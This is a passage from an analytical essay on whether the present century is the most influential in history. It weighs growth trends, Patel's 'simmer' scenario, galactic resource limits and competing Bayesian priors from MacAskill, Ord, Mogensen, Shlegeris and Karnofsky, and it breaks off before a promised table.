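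MacAskill gives two further reasons to doubt that fast growth makes the present unusually influential. Fast growth sets the present apart from the distant future but not from the next few thousand years, when he thinks the most influential people may well live. It may also make planning harder. In a stable world, someone who cares about the distant future can start a project whose benefits arrive in 300 years, with little competition. When technology keeps changing unpredictably, such plans may be worthless. Whether growth increases influence therefore depends on whether critical inventions matter more than the ability to make long-term plans.

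### What the history of growth suggests

Karnofsky sees three ways for today's growth to end. It could fade into stagnation, it could accelerate into an explosion that soon reached the limits, or a catastrophe could end it permanently. This list rules out the future that most people take for granted, in which the economy grows by a few percent a year indefinitely. That counters one reader's complaint that the list rules out almost nothing because an economy can only get bigger, get smaller or stay about the same. However, the list does not establish which of the three outcomes to expect.

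Growth was extremely slow for most of history. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.01% a year in the first thousand years AD, 0.22% between 1000 and 1820, and 2.2% between 1820 and 1998. The doubling time therefore fell from roughly 7,000 years to 315 and then to 32. Figures for the distant past involve a lot of guesswork, but the jump after 1800 is so large that no plausible correction would remove it.

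Science shows a similar pattern, although it is harder to measure. Karnofsky found that 553 of the 654 pages in *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which covers four million years, deal with the years after 1500. He acknowledges that reference works may favour the recent past.

The disagreement is over the shape of the rise. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman's 2020 analysis for Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve to thousands of years of data. The curve reflects a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. This loop keeps shortening the doubling time, which stays constant under ordinary compound growth. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, then infinitely many doublings take only 200 years. Roodman's curve reaches infinity around 2047. Nobody expects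 an infinite economy, and Karnofsky reads the result as a forecast of the fastest growth possible until the economy meets its limits.

Someone has already tested a curve of this kind against the future. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that fitted world population to a formula with the same shape:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)<sup>0.99</sup>

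The formula's denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, when the predicted population becomes infinite. The formula worked well for 30 years, giving 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the actual population was about 5.3 billion. But it gives nearly 11 billion for 2010, when there were about 7 billion people, and more than a trillion for October 2026, when there are about 8.3 billion.

The formula failed because richer people began to have fewer children, which broke the link from output to population. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the historian Bret Devereaux describes a similar, earlier mistake. Thomas Malthus wrote when Britain's death rate had begun to fall but its birth rate had not, and he mistook the resulting burst of population growth for a general law. So far, Devereaux writes, every society that has gone through such a burst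 has done so only once. Roodman's curve relies on the same loop as von Foerster's formula, so it could fail in the same way. The loop could still operate, though, because AI systems or digital people that could have ideas might make up for the missing population growth.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubts that the data ever showed a smooth acceleration. He thinks estimates of population and output for early periods are too poor to reveal one, and that the Industrial Revolution may have been a separate change rather than the latest stage of a single process. *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky's response to this criticism, describes the main alternative, which is that history may consist of distinct growth modes before agriculture, after it, and since the Industrial Revolution, each with its own typical speed.

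Hanson worked out this alternative in a 2000 paper. He concluded that if another change of mode resembled the earlier ones, it could come within a century and reduce the doubling time to two weeks or less. Even a mode with a doubling time of two years would last only 40 years if it went through 20 doublings. Karnofsky therefore thinks his conclusions would survive if Garfinkel were right, though the case for them would be somewhat weaker. This is reasonable, but two past transitions are very little evidence for the timing of a third. A reader of Karnofsky's series suggested another possibility, in which only output above subsistence grows at a steady rate. For thousands of years, that surplus would have been too small for its growth to be noticeable.

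### Evidence for a slowdown, and for AI changing it

Recent decades fit a slowdown better than an acceleration. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.3% for the world that year, and less than 2% for advanced economies. Countries that are still catching up account for much of the difference. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites a review of long-range projections, which found that growth in income per person will most likely keep declining in most countries over the coming decades. He adds that the economists who expect growth many times faster than today's are outliers.

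Falling birth rates also suggest that growth will slow. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women were having about 2.3 children on average, down from about five in the 1960s, and that more than half of countries were below 2.1, the level that keeps a population steady. It expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If new ideas depend on the number of people looking for them, a shrinking population will eventually produce fewer. MacAskill cites work by the economist Charles Jones to suggest that growth could slow, or turn negative, by the end of the coming century.

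Some economic historians doubt that growth will continue at its recent pace for even two more centuries. DeLong, in *How Much Wealthier Are We Today Than Our Counterparts of the Past*, projects that average world income will rise from $11,600 a person in 2010 to $54,000 in 2100. Extending the trend for another century gives $400,000, which he thinks the world is unlikely to reach. If he is right, the period of fast growth will last closer to four centuries than to 82.

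Economists disagree widely about whether AI will change this. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), estimated that it would raise productivity by at most about 0.7% in total over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that AI would make American output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would otherwise be. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The forecasts differ mainly in what they assume AI will be able to do. Acemoglu considers tools that help with a limited share of today's tasks. Karnofsky notes in *A note on historical economic growth* that most growth models imply an explosion if AI fully automates both research and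 production. He thinks automating research alone would be enough, and growth could begin to accelerate before then if automation sped up. AI has not yet fully automated research or production, so the lack of an explosion in 2026, with world growth at 3.3%, does not rule out a later one.

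## The objection that steady slow growth leaves no century special

Growth could slow greatly without stopping. In an interview for his podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky what would be wrong with a future in which growth fell from 2% a year to 0.5%. Patel suggested that by the time people had exhausted the growth available in this galaxy, they could probably expand to others, and nothing would have to become permanently fixed along the way.

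In July 2022, Patel published a detailed version of this future, which he called the simmer scenario. In it, growth falls to between 0.2 and 0.5% a year and stays there for about 25,000 years, which is how long he thinks people will be confined to the Milky Way. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people can settle more of space. He adds this as a fourth possibility to Karnofsky's stagnation, explosion and collapse. He claims it is plausible, but not that it is more likely than the other three.

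Patel accepts that growth of 2% a year can't last, but objects that slow growth, kept up for long enough, still brings enormous change. By his own guess, a technology as important as the computer arrives about every 50 years at today's growth rate. At a tenth of that rate, one would arrive every 500 years, so about 50 more would arrive before people left the galaxy. The economy would double every 350 years, in which time light crosses only 1/285 of the Milky Way. Patel concludes that no century would see extraordinarily important technological change by the standards of the whole period, and that lock-in would become implausible.

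The simmer scenario leaves out the kind of AI that Karnofsky expects. Patel argues that AI systems powerful enough to overturn civilization would also raise growth, causing an explosion instead. So the scenario can't show that Karnofsky is wrong about AI, but it is a good test of how much of his case would remain if he were wrong.

### What the galaxy allows

The fastest steady growth that the galaxy could support for 25,000 years depends on how large the economy can eventually become:

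growth rate ≈ ln(final size ÷ present size) ÷ number of years

The natural logarithm, ln, appears because growth compounds. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so making the final economy ten times larger adds only 2.3 ÷ 25,000, or about 0.009 percentage points, to the annual rate. Patel can therefore vary his assumptions enormously and still get similar rates.

The final size is the number of atoms in the galaxy divided by the number needed to support one economy as large as today's. Patel tries four values for the second number, from a single atom to all the atoms in the Earth. His rates fit a total of about 10<sup>57</sup> atoms. Vinding's essay *The future of growth* quotes figures from Hanson that put roughly 10<sup>57</sup> atoms in the solar system and about 10<sup>70</sup> in the galaxy, so Patel appears to have used the solar system's count by mistake. The last column of the table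 uses Karnofsky's count for the galaxy, 5 × 10<sup>69</sup>.

| Matter needed for one economy of today's size | Patel's rate | Rate with 10<sup>57</sup> atoms | Rate with 5 × 10<sup>69</sup> atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom | over 0.5% | 0.52% | 0.64% |
| One human body (10<sup>28</sup> atoms) | 0.26% | 0.27% | 0.38% |
| All human bodies (10<sup>38</sup> atoms) | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.29% |
| The whole Earth (10<sup>50</sup> atoms) | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.18% |

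The correction helps the scenario by raising every rate by about 0.12 percentage points. With 10<sup>57</sup> atoms and growth of 0.2% a year, each economy of today's size would have to fit into as much matter as about 20 million human bodies contain. With the galaxy's atoms, each could use about 1% as much matter as the Earth contains.

Karnofsky doubted these numbers when Patel mentioned them in the interview. He said the galaxy calculation didn't sound right, pointed out that there is less matter toward the galaxy's edge, and was fairly sure that 0.5% growth would still reach the limits in a reasonable time. The numbers were wrong, but the mistake had made the scenario look harder to sustain than it is. At 0.5% a year, the economy would take about 32,000 years to reach the size of one of today's economies for every atom in the galaxy. The thinner matter at the edge makes little difference.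 Even if nine-tenths of the galaxy's atoms were out of reach, the sustainable growth rate would fall by only 0.009 percentage points.

The arithmetic shows that physical limits permit such growth, but not that growth would settle at such a rate. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth gives a reason to doubt that it would. Over the last 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially, but the growth rate of income per person has stayed constant. Economists would expect this if new ideas keep getting harder to find. In models with this feature, growth in income per person slows when growth in the number of researchers slows. If the number of researchers stopped rising, income growth would fall toward zero instead of levelling off at 0.2%.

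To keep growing slowly, an economy would therefore probably need a growing population or machines that did research. Settlers on other planets might provide the population growth, but a population that grew by 0.1% a year for 25,000 years would end up about 70 billion times as large as it began.

### The end of the 25,000 years

Patel chose 25,000 years because he puts the nearest galaxy 25,000 light years away. The object at about that distance is the Canis Major Dwarf, a collection of stars that some astronomers don't consider a galaxy. It has perhaps 1% as many stars as the Milky Way, and 1% more resources would support growth of 0.2% a year for about five more years.

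The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away. If growth inside the Milky Way had to last until people could reach Andromeda, the highest steady rate would be about 0.006% a year, even if every atom held a world economy. That is below Maddison's estimate of 0.01% a year for the first thousand years AD.

Patel assumes that after people leave the galaxy, they spread outward at a steady speed and make each new region as productive as the last. The settled region is a sphere, so the economy grows in proportion to the cube of time, and its annual growth rate in year *t* is 3 ÷ *t*. That is 0.012% after 25,000 years and 0.0003% after a million. At first, growth would be slower than this formula implies, because the space between galaxies is almost empty. Patel thinks that trade and specialization across more and more regions might keep raising productivity, perhaps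 fast enough for exponential growth to continue forever. But he concedes that trade would be very costly between partners who wait thousands of years for a reply.

Unless trade has that effect, growth collapses once people have filled the galaxy. The 250 centuries of the simmer would then stand out sharply from the millions of centuries after them, and people today would be living at the beginning of an unusual era. Karnofsky's timeline shows something similar for a delay of 100,000 years. But none of this yet distinguishes one century of the era from another.

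### This century's share of the growth

Karnofsky's main reply to Patel was that the present would look unusual even if growth slowed. If growth fell to 0.5% and stayed there forever, people today would have lived in "the 200-year period when we had 2 percent growth". He thought that period would be the fastest-changing in human history, though "not by a ton". If growth fell to 0.1% or 0.01%, it would take longer to reach its limits, but the present would look even more unusual.

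Over a century, growth of 2% a year multiplies the economy by about 7.2, while growth of 0.2% multiplies it by about 1.2. Over an 80-year life, a person would see the economy grow by 17% at the lower rate and become nearly five times as large at the higher rate.

Logarithms also make it possible to say how much of the total growth falls in each century. The logarithm of 7.2 is 1.98, and the logarithm of the slow century's multiple is 0.20. Suppose growth stays at 2% for the present century and at 0.2% for the next 249. This century's share of all proportional growth is then

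1.98 ÷ (1.98 + 249 × 0.20) ≈ 3.8%

Each later century has about 0.4%. The same calculation for other rates shows what happens if growth slows by more or by less.

| Annual growth after this century | Growth over one later century | This century's share of 25,000 years' growth | Each later century's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 65% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 22% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 7.4% | 0.4% |
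| 0.01% | 1% | 44% | 0.2% |

Patel is right that most of the change would happen at other times. At 0.2% a year, more than 96% of the growth in these 25,000 years would come after the present century. But this century could still be special, because it would have ten times as much growth as any later one. The objection gets weaker the more growth slows, so it is strongest at the top of Patel's range of later growth rates, where the present century grows only four times as fast as later ones.

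The argument about atoms limits how far slow growth can reduce this century's share of total growth. It allows only about 82 centuries' worth of 2% growth, and slower growth spreads this over more centuries without adding to the total. So this century's share can't fall below about 1.2% while people remain in the galaxy, however long they take to fill it. By Patel's rule, another billion years of expansion into space would lower the share only to about 1%.

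This century may not be the fastest-growing, though. Patel asked whether a century of 8% growth during the Industrial Revolution would have been the most important one. No century has grown that fast, since 8% a year would make the economy about 2,200 times larger over 100 years. But Karnofsky agreed with the general point and said that, judged by growth, this century looks less special than the last one or two.

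Vinding offers evidence that the peak may already have passed. The world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 and has doubled three times since, yet it now grows only a little over half as fast. Previously, apart from rare fluctuations, growth was always faster after three doublings. If the rate never recovers, the twentieth century will be the one that stands out in a simmering future. A gradual slowdown would also make the present century stand out less from those that follow. If growth were 1% in the next century and 0.5% in the one after, before settling at 0.2%, those two centuries would have shares of about 1.9% and 0.9%, compared with 3.7% for the present one.

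### Counting output or inventions instead

The present century hardly matters if growth is measured in absolute terms, as the amount of output added. At 2% a year, the present century adds 6.2 economies of today's size. The first century of 0.2% growth after it adds only 1.6, but each later century starts from a larger economy, and within 800 years a century of slow growth would add more than the present one does. By the end of the 25,000 years, the economy would be about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> times as large as today's, and the final century would add 18% of that total.

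On this measure, the last century before growth collapses does stand out in the simmer scenario. If the economy then grew with the volume of settled space, each century would add a little more than the one before, and after roughly 100,000 years centuries would match and then exceed what the last century of the simmer added.

Patel uses the number of major technologies as an example. If one arrives every 50 years in the present century and every 500 years after that, the present century has two and the next 249 centuries have about 50 combined. Those two are about 4% of the technologies across all 250 centuries, which is almost exactly the present century's share of proportional growth. The figures match because Patel assumes that technologies arrive in proportion to the growth rate, so his count adds no new information.

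That assumption is doubtful at the low end of his range. In the last row of the table of sustainable rates, people copy the present economy across the galaxy but get no more out of each atom than they do on Earth today. With the right number of atoms, this is enough for growth of 0.18% a year. An economy could therefore come close to simmering for 25,000 years with hardly any new technology except interstellar travel. The 50 inventions can arrive only if people become more productive as well as more numerous, and the growth rate of total output doesn't show whether they are becoming more productive.

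The inventions also wouldn't arrive at regular intervals. If they came at random, at an average of one every 500 years, about 45 of the 249 slow centuries would see at least one. About four of those would see two or more and so match the present. The other 200 or so would see none. Centuries can therefore differ greatly even when the average rate is slow. Maddison estimates that growth averaged 0.22% a year from 1000 to 1820, which is within Patel's range. Those eight centuries included the Black Death, the printing press, the European conquest of the Americas and the Scientific Revolution. Patel credits the printing press with wars, revolutions and new religions. People who lived through its spread in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries could reasonably have thought their time more eventful than the twelfth century, even though the world economy was barely growing.

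### Growth and influence

None of these measures is the same as influence in MacAskill's sense. Vinding considers three ways growth and influence might be connected. Influence might be greatest when proportional growth is fastest. He compares civilization to a balloon with shifting patterns on its surface, where the patterns present during inflation become large and leave a mark, unlike those that appear before or after. Influence might instead follow absolute growth, which would put its peak far in the future. Or it might have been greatest in the distant past, when there were so few people that each made up a much larger share of humanity, about a thousand times today's share in a world of eight million.

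Vinding finds the first idea plausible but far from clear. The second doesn't fit the definition of influence well. In the last century of the simmer, a sum that would now pay for a large project would be a tiny part of the economy, and changing the direction of civilization would mean acting across countless star systems. People alive now have an advantage over those distant descendants because humanity has not yet spread out. Someone born in 500 years, when the economy was growing at 0.2%, would have the same advantage if everyone still lived on Earth.

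An example from Karnofsky's interview with Patel also counts against tying influence closely to growth. Karnofsky asked what someone who foresaw the Industrial Revolution could usefully have done. He suggested that they might have tried to improve ideas about rights and government in the country where it would happen, and that Enlightenment thinkers such as John Locke had in effect done this. Their ideas spread widely because Britain became so powerful. But Locke died in 1704, when the world economy was still growing slowly. If Karnofsky is right about him, Locke was influential because he lived shortly before a burst of growth, and his ideas were already in place when it began.

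Patel answered that these thinkers had not foreseen the Industrial Revolution, and that someone who had might have held harmful political views. He gave Karl Marx as an example. Karnofsky accepted that the case proves little about what people can plan. It does show that a century's growth rate is a poor guide to how much its inhabitants affect later centuries.

Karnofsky told Patel that his central claim is about AI, not growth, and that he wrote about the strangeness of the present to answer people who dismiss that claim as too crazy. People who already accept that this century is in the top 80, he said, need much less evidence to believe that it is the most important. But he moved from the 80 most significant centuries "by economic growth standards" to "the 80 most important centuries", and the atoms argument supports only the first description. Someone who expects slow, steady growth can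 accept that this is among the fastest-growing centuries there will ever be and still ask why its people should have more influence than those who come later.

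## Whether the claim is too improbable to believe

MacAskill argues that anyone who thinks people alive today have more influence than those who come later needs extraordinary evidence. If civilization lasts, almost everyone who ever lives will live in the future, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if the most influential people were alive now. Some of his critics agree that no existing argument could overcome a starting probability as low as his, but they think he set it too low. Their own starting probabilities are thousands or even trillions of times higher.

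### The base-rate argument

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. MacAskill sets his using Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were random members of a chosen group of observers, called their reference class. In a population of *n* people, the prior probability of being among the *m* who have the most of some quality is *m*/*n*. For example, the prior probability of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million, or 1 in 54,000. MacAskill sees no reason to treat influence differently.

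He then estimates how many people are still to come. Even with only a billion people in each of the ten million centuries for which the Earth should stay habitable, there would be 10<sup>16</sup>. If their descendants settled 0.1% of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, with as many people around each, there would be 10<sup>24</sup>, or a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is

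10<sup>6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>24</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>

This probability is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only 100 trillion people to come, it would be one in 100 million.

Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. The Bayes factor measures its strength, as the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

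Bayes factor = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds after it. (A footnote in MacAskill's working paper defines the Bayes factor as the odds after the evidence, but his calculation uses the correct ratio.) A prior of one in 100 million means odds of about 1 to 100 million, and a probability of one in ten means odds of 1 to 9. Moving from the first to the second requires a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. A prior of one in a million trillion would require a Bayes factor of about 10<sup>17</sup>.

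A randomized trial with a barely statistically significant result has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive" on one standard scale. Reaching a combined factor of 10 million would take about 15 such trials, all independent and with results in the same direction. The case for a time of perils or an approaching lock-in consists mostly of informal arguments about events that have not happened yet. MacAskill doubts that these arguments deserve much more weight than a single good trial.

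### Fishiness

People often rightly believe improbable things. Someone who deals a shuffled pack of cards face up sees one order out of about 10<sup>68</sup>, and has no reason to doubt what they see. But if the cards come out sorted by suit, each suit running from two to ace, the dealer should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack.

MacAskill calls such a result "fishy" because it is improbable and another explanation, which is not wildly improbable itself, would make it likely. Suppose the dealer was 99.9% sure of having shuffled, and an unshuffled pack comes out in perfect order half the time. The chance of forgetting to shuffle and then seeing a perfect order is 1 in 2,000, far greater than 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>. Forgetting to shuffle would not explain an ordinary jumble of cards.

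People who conclude that they are among the most influential ever may instead have reasoned badly, perhaps because nearby events are easier to notice or because the conclusion suits them. MacAskill would not suspect this of someone who concluded that their century was the 1,047th most influential.

MacAskill had put rough numbers on this idea in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Suppose people at the hinge of history would certainly see signs of it, and people in one century in a hundred would see equally convincing signs by mistake. The Bayes factor is then 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thinks one century in a hundred is a conservative estimate, because early Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars could all have looked decisive at the time. If people would be mistaken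 in ten centuries in a hundred, the Bayes factor would be only 10.

Supporters can reply that nobody before 1945 had evidence comparable to nuclear weapons. But humans have existed for only about 2,000 centuries. Even if no earlier century had produced a false alarm, that record would be too short to show that false alarms happen less than once in ten million centuries, as a Bayes factor of 10 million requires. To justify a factor that large, supporters would need a very reliable understanding of how extinction or lock-in would come about.

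One reader of the post pointed out that, by this reasoning, people who really did live at the hinge of history would be right not to believe it.

### The chance of a short future

The prior of 1 in 100,000 came from a calculation that MacAskill later corrected. He supposed that civilization had a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, until about when the last stars form. This gives an expected future of at least a million centuries, so he set the prior for any one century at one in a million. He then raised it to 1 in 100,000 by considering only the first tenth of that period.

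William Kiely objected in the comments that this was the wrong way to average over short and long futures. Mogensen later made the point more generally. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions. If we knew that *N* was *n*, the prior probability of being among the million most influential would be 1/*n*. Because we don't know, we have to weight each value of 1/*n* by the probability of that future:

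prior = Σ (1/*n*) × P(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*)

This is the expectation of 1/*N*, which can be very different from one divided by the expectation of *N*. A small chance of an enormous future makes the expected population enormous but barely lowers the expectation of 1/*N*, which depends mostly on the short futures.

Mogensen supposes that there is a 10% chance that the current generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. In that case *N* is 7,700, and this possibility alone contributes

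0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 0.000013

to the prior, or about 1 in 77,000. However many people might live in the other futures, they cannot reduce this contribution. The result is 13 orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, and the Bayes factor needed to reach one in ten falls from about 10<sup>17</sup> to about 8,600.

Much of the remaining improbability comes from comparing individuals. Even in the last generation, a random person would have only a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among its million most influential members. For a claim about the century as a whole, the prior is far higher. If civilization ends this century, this is automatically the most influential century left, so the prior must be at least as high as the chance of that happening. Kiely worked out two examples:

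- With a 1% risk of extinction in every century, the prior for the present one is 4.65%.
- With a 10% risk this century, followed by certain survival until the thousandth, it is 10.09%. Dividing one by the expected number of centuries would give only 0.11%.

MacAskill also accepts the self-indication assumption, which makes a future more likely in proportion to how many people live in it. Mogensen's result still holds if influence is unrelated to when people live. On its own, the assumption would undo Mogensen's correction, because multiplying each 1/*n* by *n* returns the prior to one over the expected population. But people also know that they are among roughly the first 100 billion humans. The larger the total population, the less likely a random person is to come so early, and this cancels the extra weight on large populations.

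In reply to Kiely, MacAskill accepted that he had averaged wrongly, but he thought the error made little difference to what people should do. He argued that being the most influential person matters much less in a short future than in a vast one, so longtermists should consider only vast futures, in which the prior is tiny. The claim in his 2020 paper also assumes an astronomical number of future people.

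Kiely answered that people whose future turns out to be short may have had the power to make it long. Suppose civilization faces one great challenge this century and will last for billions of years if it succeeds. If it fails, few people will ever have lived, but those alive now will have had an enormous opportunity. By considering only futures that turn out to be vast, MacAskill leaves out every case in which people had this opportunity and wasted it. Kiely is right, and this is a good reason to prefer Mogensen's version of the claim, in which only the *expected* number of future people must be astronomical.

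However, a high prior of this kind does not show that anyone has much influence. If an unavoidable disaster killed everyone in 2090, this century would still count as the most influential one left. If the risk of extinction were 10% and people could remove a hundredth of it, their efforts would have a 0.1% chance of saving the future. That would be great influence, but the estimate would have to come from studying particular dangers and what people can do about them.

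Including past people does not strengthen MacAskill's argument. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is at most 1 in 100,000. But Mogensen points out that nobody can choose to act in the past, and that MacAskill thinks people have more influence now than at any earlier time.

### Events that can happen only once

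Ord rejects the assumption that every century has an equal chance of being the most influential. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once. If such an event has the same chance of happening in each century until it occurs, it is more likely to occur in an early century than in a late one. At 1% per century, it has a 1% chance of occurring in the first century but only a 0.37% chance of occurring in the hundredth, because it will probably have happened by then.

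Nobody knows the true chance per century. Ord starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. Each century without the event then makes the high values less plausible. If *p* is the unknown chance, then after *n* centuries without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

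with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The probability is 1/2 for the first century and 1/3 for the second. After 100 centuries without the event, it is 1/102. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability for the present century is 1/2,002.

Ord thinks chances close to 0 or 1 are more plausible than those in the middle, so he prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives those extremes more weight. The probability for the next century is then 1/(2*n* + 2), or 1/4,002 after 2,000 centuries. Both results are far higher than 1 in 100,000.

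MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on when the count begins. Ord starts with the first *Homo sapiens*, but someone could also start with the Industrial Revolution or the first mammals. With approximate dates, the results are:

| Start of the count | Centuries so far | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 2.5 | 1 in 4.5 | 1 in 7 |
| Civilization | 100 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 202 |
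| *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 4,002 |
| The genus *Homo* | 25,000 | 1 in 25,002 | 1 in 50,002 |
| Mammals | 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4 million |

Ord's main remedy is to count people instead of centuries. Human populations were so small for so long that starting the count earlier makes little difference. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the chance of a decisive event in the coming century rises to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior. MacAskill agrees that the case for counting people is strong. He also admits that his own method depends on the reference class, but thinks it handles this sensibly, since it is harder to be the funniest person in Britain than the funniest in Scotland.

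His deeper objection is that Ord has changed the question. Ord gives a probability to an event, such as a lock-in this century, while MacAskill gives one to being the most influential person or living at the most influential time. Under Laplace's rule, the first person ever to live would have a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. If there were going to be exactly three people, their chances would add up to

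1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

although one of the three must be the strongest. For an event that may never happen, a total of 3/4 makes sense, because the other quarter is the chance that it doesn't. Ord agrees that he would not use the rule for qualities such as strength when the total population is known.

Another commenter illustrated the difference with names. The first year in which anyone was named Steve was probably early in the history of names, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. Lock-in and extinction are like the first Steve, while influence is like the number of Steves, unless one event removes the influence of everyone who comes later.

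Ord also thinks that MacAskill's prior implies too much. If extinction or lock-in were going to happen next century, it would not be surprising for this century or the next to be the most influential. Someone who gives this century only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most influential must therefore think that either is extremely unlikely soon. Ord finds it suspicious to reach that conclusion without examining any of the risks.

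Ord's own prior has a problem too. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event was only 1 in 2,001, and Ord concedes that this "reflects poorly on the prior". The Jeffreys prior gives a higher chance, about 1 in 79. MacAskill suggested that such a long wait should make people favour priors on which a decisive event is rare. For example, suppose someone began by giving equal weight to Laplace's rule and to a theory on which the event almost never happens. After 2,000 centuries without the event, they should give Laplace's rule a weight of only about 1 in 2,000.

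But those centuries provide little evidence about a danger that people have only recently become able to create. No medieval king could have caused human extinction or fixed the values of every later generation. The philosopher Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that the chance of lock-in should depend more on the level of technology than on the date. If so, the long uneventful past is not strong evidence against Ord's conclusion or for MacAskill's.

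MacAskill accepts that earlier generations should get more weight, though he would treat this as evidence that changes the prior rather than as part of the prior. He thinks Ord's priors favour early people too strongly. These objections weaken Ord's figure of 1 in 20 more than his weaker claim that the prior should fall over time. That weaker claim is enough to undermine a prior of one in a million trillion, but it doesn't provide a precise replacement.

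### The surprise of being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that MacAskill has mistaken what is surprising about our position. If a trillion trillion people are going to live, the chance that a random one of them is among the first 100 billion is

10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 10<sup>24</sup> = 10<sup>−13</sup>

or one in ten trillion. Yet if the future really is that large, we *are* among the first 100 billion or so, however improbable that was. Shlegeris estimates that a tenth of the people who have lived so far are alive now, so living in the most influential century would be only about ten times as surprising as being this early.

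He treats whether early times are decisive as a separate question, one he would answer as if he did not know when he lived, and he finds it quite plausible that they are. A small early population could die out after a volcanic eruption, while people spread across distant galaxies could never all die in the same disaster. Technology might also create dangers before it provided permanent protection against them, so that most of the danger would come near the beginning.

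Shlegeris's argument makes a large difference to the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential century occurs while the first 100 billion or so people are alive, and a tenth of those people are alive now. This century would then have about a 1% chance of being the most influential. The 10% figure is invented, but it is a judgement about how civilizations develop, and such a judgement need not be as low as one in a million trillion.

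MacAskill partly agrees. He considers the small size of present civilization grounds for a major update in favour of the claim, and the remaining dispute is over how large that update should be. That early people have more of the future ahead of them adds little by itself. By his calculation, the first person who ever lives has only twice as many lives ahead of them as the person in the middle.

If the surprising thing is how early we live, that might need its own explanation. Perhaps the future will be short, in which case we aren't unusually early. Or perhaps we are living in a simulation of an early period, since our descendants might find such periods especially interesting to study. MacAskill raised the simulation possibility in 2019 but was reluctant to rely on it, because ordinary mistakes in the arguments seemed a simpler explanation.

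Ord's prior has the same difficulty with a vast future. In its simplest form, it matches the physicist Richard Gott's argument that there is an *x*% chance that we are in the first *x*% of all people who will ever live. The chance that a trillion trillion people will ever live is then only one in ten trillion. A commenter objected that Ord had made great influence likely only in short futures. Ord replied that each tenfold increase in the size of the future makes it a tenth as likely, so the expected number of future people is infinite. This keeps the expected value of preventing extinction high, but only by relying on ever smaller chances of ever larger futures, and Ord warned that the result may be brittle.

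### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky replies to the base-rate argument in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (2021). He thinks people have many reasons to consider this century special before they look at AI in detail, such as how early it comes and how fast the economy is growing. The evidence about AI therefore doesn't have to overcome all of MacAskill's prior.

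If the most important century were certain to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing, the present century would have a prior probability of 1 in 80, and a Bayes factor of about 9 would raise that to 1 in 10. The growth argument does not make this certain. If there is only a 10% chance that the most important century is among those 80, the prior falls to 1 in 800 and the Bayes factor needed rises to about 90. That is a demanding standard, but MacAskill's far smaller prior requires a Bayes factor of 11 million, which is more than 100,000 times higher.

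Ben Snodin complains in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* that MacAskill's paper doesn't really give figures for his prior and final probability. MacAskill's 2019 post does give a final probability of between 0.1% and 1%, after allowing for how early we are, how fast the economy is growing and the fact that everyone lives on one planet. He said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable". The starting point of 1 in 800 falls inside it. Getting from that range to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of between 11 and 111, so MacAskill and Karnofsky disagree mainly about whether the specific evidence, especially about AI, is that strong.

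### This century, this millennium and slow growth

The priors give the present century very different probabilities, but they all give a much higher probability to the next thousand years as a whole. The first three rows of this table show the probability that the most influential century falls in the period, and the other rows show the probability that a decisive event happens in it. The rows that count people are calculated by assuming that each coming century adds a twentieth of the number who have lived so far.

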